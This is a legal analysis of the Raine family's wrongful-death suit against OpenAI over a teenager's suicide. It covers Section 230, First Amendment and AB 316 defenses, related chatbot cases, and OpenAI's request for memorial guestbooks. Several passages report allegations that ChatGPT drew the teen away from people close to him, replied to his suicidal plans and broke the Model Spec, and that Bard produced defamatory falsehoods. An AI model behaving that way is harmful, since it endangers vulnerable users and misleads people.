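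No appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot. The closest ruling came in March 2026 from Richard Seeborg, the chief judge of the federal district court in San Francisco. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors who had lost money to scammers advertising on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI tool had written parts of the ads. In one example from the case, recounted in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026), a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week, and it added lines about no longer living from paycheck to paycheck. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that such language "is still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not protect Meta. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, he did apply Section 230 to claims that Meta's algorithms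 had spread ads written by the scammers themselves.

By this reasoning, Adam's prompts would not make him the author of ChatGPT's replies. Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that *Bouck* may leave little protection for new text a model writes, as opposed to text it copies from its sources or its user.

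A state judge does not have to follow *Bouck*, in which Seeborg was deciding only whether the investors had alleged enough to continue. In June Seeborg dismissed the suit anyway, because federal securities law ruled out their claims. But Jonathan Blavin, who has defended the chatbot company Character Technologies, wrote with Andrew Nguyen that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 where AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to a July 2026 summary by their firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson.

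As a fallback, the family can argue that its design claims do not treat OpenAI as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that claims about design and safety features have sometimes avoided Section 230 in this way. The argument fits the allegations about missing age checks and parental alerts well, but it fits less well where the family objects to what ChatGPT told Adam, because the design flaw there is hard to separate from the words.

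### The First Amendment

In its account of OpenAI's answer, NBC News mentions Section 230 but no First Amendment defense. OpenAI may still raise one, since California judges readily let defendants amend their answers. When the family sued, legal experts told Daily Journal that the case could depend on that defense. The First Amendment restrains the government, but it can also limit a private lawsuit. Middle Tennessee State University explains that in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state exercises its power when its courts use tort law to punish speech.

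OpenAI could cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself sued over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court rejected their claims, partly because the First Amendment protected the song. But Osbourne had recorded it for the general public, while ChatGPT was replying to one teenager about his own plans. The Raines could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable despite its First Amendment argument. The station had run a contest that sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles, and one of them forced another driver off the road.

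Character Technologies relied on the Osbourne litigation in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims proceed and accepted that she could sue over the app as a product. Mealey's (2025), a legal news service, reported that Conway had found that the chatbot's output was not protected speech, and Courthouse News reported the ruling similarly.

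In *Garcia*, Judge Conway wrote only that the court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to a heading from her order quoted in Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Character Technologies could have raised the argument again with more evidence, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. *Garcia* supports the Raines' argument that a chatbot can be a product, though it applied Florida law. It does not help on Section 230, because Character Technologies had not raised that defense, as Fortune (2025) noted.

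### Newer chatbot cases

In the Soelberg case, a man killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, to dismiss or pause the suit because the mother's estate had a similar one in state court, but he refused on April 13, 2026. He held only that the state case might not resolve the federal one, which is a narrower ruling than the Courthouse News headline *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* suggests. No ruling from him on Section 230 or the First Amendment in that case has become widely known.

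One of Seeborg's reasons does bear on foreseeability. He wrote that what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about the risk of Soelberg harming himself might differ from what it knew about the risk to his mother. The same distinction between harm to the user and harm to others separates *Raine* from the litigation over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI argued there that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing over the shooting replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. It is harder for OpenAI to argue in *Raine* that it could not have known, because Adam typed his own suicidal thoughts into ChatGPT for months.

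In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its Bard chatbot. She acknowledged that the case raised new questions about AI but decided the motion on ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The article mentions no Section 230 defense.

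### What AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not, for example, escape liability by arguing that GPT-4o acted on its own when it broke the Model Spec.

Under AB 316, defendants can still raise other defenses, such as disputing causation or foreseeability or arguing that other people share the fault. The law therefore does not stop OpenAI from arguing misuse or blaming others for Adam's death. As a state law, it also could not override Section 230.

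AB 316 may not apply to Adam's death. He died almost nine months before it took effect, and under section 3 of the Civil Code, no part of the code is retroactive unless the legislature expressly declares it so. The Raines could argue that AB 316 only governs what a defendant may say at trial, and that their trial has not begun. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument. In *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004), the California Supreme Court refused to apply a new rule about workplace safety evidence to an earlier accident, because doing so would have widened the defendant's liability for past conduct. But this may matter little in practice to the Raines, because none of the defenses OpenAI has reportedly raised depends on ChatGPT having acted autonomously.

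## Why did OpenAI ask for a list of memorial attendees?

OpenAI has not publicly explained why it wanted documents from Adam's memorial services. It was most likely looking for witnesses. Its account of his death depends on his history and on how the people around him responded, and the guests at his memorial probably included many people who would know about both.

The request became public in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a document that OpenAI's lawyers had sent the family. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed* quotes the document, which asked for everything the family had about "memorial services or events in the honor of the decedent", including videos, photographs and eulogies, as well as "invitation or attendance lists or guestbooks". In November, Matteo Wong's Atlantic article *The New Brutality of OpenAI* reported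 that OpenAI had also asked who had cared for or supervised Adam over the previous five years. It dates the requests to September 2025, which was within about five weeks of the lawsuit and well before OpenAI filed its answer. The exact date is not public.

OpenAI's request, as quoted, was a little narrower than a demand that the Raines list everyone who attended, which is how most people took it. In California, a document request covers only documents that already exist, so the family might have had to hand over a guestbook but would not have had to write a list. To get names that nobody had written down, OpenAI would have had to send a written question, called an interrogatory, which is probably how it asked about Adam's caregivers.

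### How discovery requests work in California

Section 2017.010 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets each side ask for anything that is not privileged and is relevant to the subject of the lawsuit, if it is admissible at trial or "reasonably calculated to lead to" evidence that is. This is a loose test. A jury would probably never see the guestbook, but OpenAI could use it to find a friend who could testify. The section also specifically lets each side find out who has relevant knowledge and where to reach them.

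A defendant can send document requests as soon as the case begins, without asking the judge. The family then has 30 days to respond in writing. For each category, they can agree to produce the documents, state that they have none, or object on grounds such as privacy. The response to a request sent in September would normally have been due in October, when the Financial Times reported on the request, though lawyers often give each other extra time.

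If the family objects, the lawyers must first try to settle the dispute themselves. OpenAI can then ask the judge to compel the family to produce the documents, but it has to give specific facts showing why it needs them. The family can also go to the judge first and ask for a protective order, which could block the request, narrow it or keep the documents confidential. Section 2017.020 requires the judge to limit discovery if its burden, expense or intrusiveness "clearly outweighs" the likelihood that it will lead to admissible evidence.

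OpenAI needs names because it must subpoena people outside the case rather than send them document requests. A lawyer in California can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. A friend or teacher who received one could have to answer questions under oath and bring any messages exchanged with Adam, unless a judge canceled or limited the subpoena. Harrison Dupré wrote that the family's lawyers hinted OpenAI might subpoena almost everyone in Adam's life.

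### Was the request relevant?

OpenAI has a strong argument for talking to people who knew Adam. It disputes that ChatGPT caused his death and blames others for missing his distress, while the Raines say ChatGPT drew him away from the people close to him. His friends and relatives could say whether he withdrew from them and, if so, whether that began before he used ChatGPT. The five-year period also makes sense, because Adam told ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

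In August 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Adam had also lost his place on the school basketball team and had moved to an online program after a bowel condition got worse. His coaches, teachers and doctors might know how much this affected him, so OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to ask them, whether or not its request for the guestbook was justified.

These witnesses might not help OpenAI. Hill also reported that some of Adam's friends did not believe the news at first, because he was known as a prankster. If his friends testified that they had noticed nothing wrong, OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that he had shown "obvious signs of distress" to the people around him.

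The parents seek damages for the loss of Adam's companionship, so a jury would also have to consider how close they were to him. A parent's eulogy could be evidence of that, and California's hearsay rule would not stop OpenAI from using the parents' own words against them. Families in wrongful death cases often show the jury photographs and videos, which the defendant will want to see before trial. Because the Raines are claiming funeral and burial costs, they have little basis to object to producing the bills.

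However, California does not compensate families for grief in a wrongful death claim. The state supreme court confirmed this in *Krouse v. Graham* (1977), and the standard jury instruction tells jurors not to consider grief. A video of people mourning Adam would therefore add little on damages, unless it also showed something about his relationship with his parents. The guestbook would add even less, because it might include people who barely knew him and omit close friends who did not attend.

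### Could OpenAI have found witnesses another way?

Chris Williams, writing for the legal news site Above the Law, accepted that there was a "coherent legal rationale" for contacting people close to Adam, given the claim that ChatGPT had isolated him. But he doubted that a memorial service was a proper place to look for them, and thought Adam's social media would have been a much less intrusive source.

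The objection is right, but social media may not be the best alternative. A teenager's private messages can reveal far more about him and his friends than a guestbook can. OpenAI could instead have asked the parents to name his closest friends, the relatives he saw most, and his teachers, coaches and doctors. It could also have questioned the parents under oath. These steps would have identified most of the useful witnesses without collecting the names of people who came only to support the family.

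Those guests are not parties to the lawsuit. California's constitution protects their privacy even against a private company, but the protection for names and contact details is fairly weak. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (2017), an employee suing the retailer Marshalls over wages asked for contact details for its other employees across California. The state supreme court ordered the company to provide them and held that a party seeking private information does not always have to show a compelling need for it.

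The Raines could argue that a list of mourners is more sensitive than a list of employees, especially if many of the mourners were Adam's teenage friends. A judge could also make disclosure less intrusive by giving Adam's friends a chance to object first, or by forbidding OpenAI to contact them except through the family's lawyers. In *Pioneer Electronics v. Superior Court* (2007), the state supreme court approved a plan to write to customers who had complained about a DVD player and let them object before the company disclosed their details.

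A judge would probably have ordered the family to produce the funeral bills and any memorial photographs or videos they planned to use at trial, and to name the people who knew Adam well. OpenAI would have had more trouble getting the full guestbook, because it could have found most of the same witnesses in other ways.

### Lawful, but was it normal or decent?

OpenAI was allowed to send the request even if a judge would not have enforced all of it. The discovery rules let lawyers ask broadly and leave it to the other side to object.

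Parts of the request were also ordinary. Lawyers ask for witnesses' names so often that California's courts include the question on a standard form. They also tend to make their first document requests broad because they expect to negotiate. This request uses the stock legal phrase "including but not limited to". OpenAI's lawyers may have adapted a standard list for wrongful death cases and given little thought to how parents would feel when they read it. The family's lawyers called the request "unusual", though they had an interest in saying so.

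Even if that was OpenAI's reason, it wouldn't excuse the request. The State Bar of California's voluntary civility guidelines advise lawyers to request only documents they reasonably need and not to use requests to harass or embarrass people. OpenAI could have first asked about Adam's friends, then asked about the memorial only if the answers left gaps. Instead, about five months after he died, it asked his parents for eulogies and guestbooks.

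### Why the request drew anger

The family's lawyers told the Financial Times that the request was "intentional harassment". Jay Edelson, their lead lawyer, called the company's requests "despicable" in The Atlantic and accused it of "going after grieving parents". The harassment accusation is legal as well as moral, since a California judge can penalize a party for using discovery to cause "unwarranted annoyance, embarrassment, or oppression". The request's breadth gives the accusation some support, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI meant to hurt the family.

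People who work on AI were angry too. Ed Newton-Rex, a musician who campaigns for ethical AI training, called the request "absolutely sickening", and the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "What on earth." Much of this criticism was about decency, so a lawyer could agree with it and still think some of the documents were relevant.

Williams speculated in Above the Law about a more serious motive, that OpenAI expected many similar lawsuits and wanted an aggressive strategy that would discourage people from suing. A family might well hesitate to sue if their child's friends could have to testify. Many families have sued since, including seven more plaintiffs in November 2025, weeks after the request became public. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on December 1, 2026, describes families still pursuing cases,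 including the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. The request may still have deterred others, since families who decided against suing would rarely say so publicly.

### The subpoenas to nonprofits

Wong's article connected the request to OpenAI's treatment of its critics in another case. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups said the subpoenas were too broad and looked like legal intimidation. OpenAI suspected that Musk was involved with some of its critics.

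One of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoena to Encode as a routine part of litigation. The same argument is the best defense of the memorial request, though Kwon was not talking about the Raines.

The comparison with the nonprofits supports the view that OpenAI asks for a lot of information in litigation and accepts the bad publicity. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted to punish the Raines. The nonprofits were not parties to Musk's lawsuit and had reason to think that OpenAI was using the suit to investigate their policy work. The Raines sued OpenAI and made Adam's relationships part of their case, so OpenAI had a better reason to ask them questions. But the memorial request was much more personal, and Adam's friends had taken no part in any dispute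 with the company.

### What became of the request?

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Harrison Dupré asked about the request. On December 17, 2025, OpenAI updated its statement on mental health litigation to say that it would continue "only seeking information that's relevant to the case". It presented this as one of its November principles, although the November list does not cover what information it would seek. The update does not mention the memorial or answer the main objection, since a request for relevant documents can still be needlessly intrusive.

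As of December 5, 2026, there is no public record of whether the family produced the documents, whether OpenAI narrowed or withdrew its request, or whether the court ruled on it. This is not unusual, because California lawyers exchange discovery requests and responses without filing them in court. The public normally learns of them only if one side files a motion or somebody shows them to a reporter.

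If the family objected, OpenAI normally had 45 days to ask the judge to compel a fuller response, though both sides could agree in writing to a later date. For a request sent in September and answered on time, that period would have ended between mid-November and mid-December 2025. If OpenAI missed the deadline, it lost the right to force a fuller response to that request, but it could still pursue the same witnesses through other kinds of discovery.

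In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court paused discovery motions but not the lawyers' negotiations. The stay did not mention the memorial, so it does not show that the request was still in dispute. Judge Schulman could rule on the request if either side brings it to him. He could also set common limits on what OpenAI may ask the other families about their own memorials.
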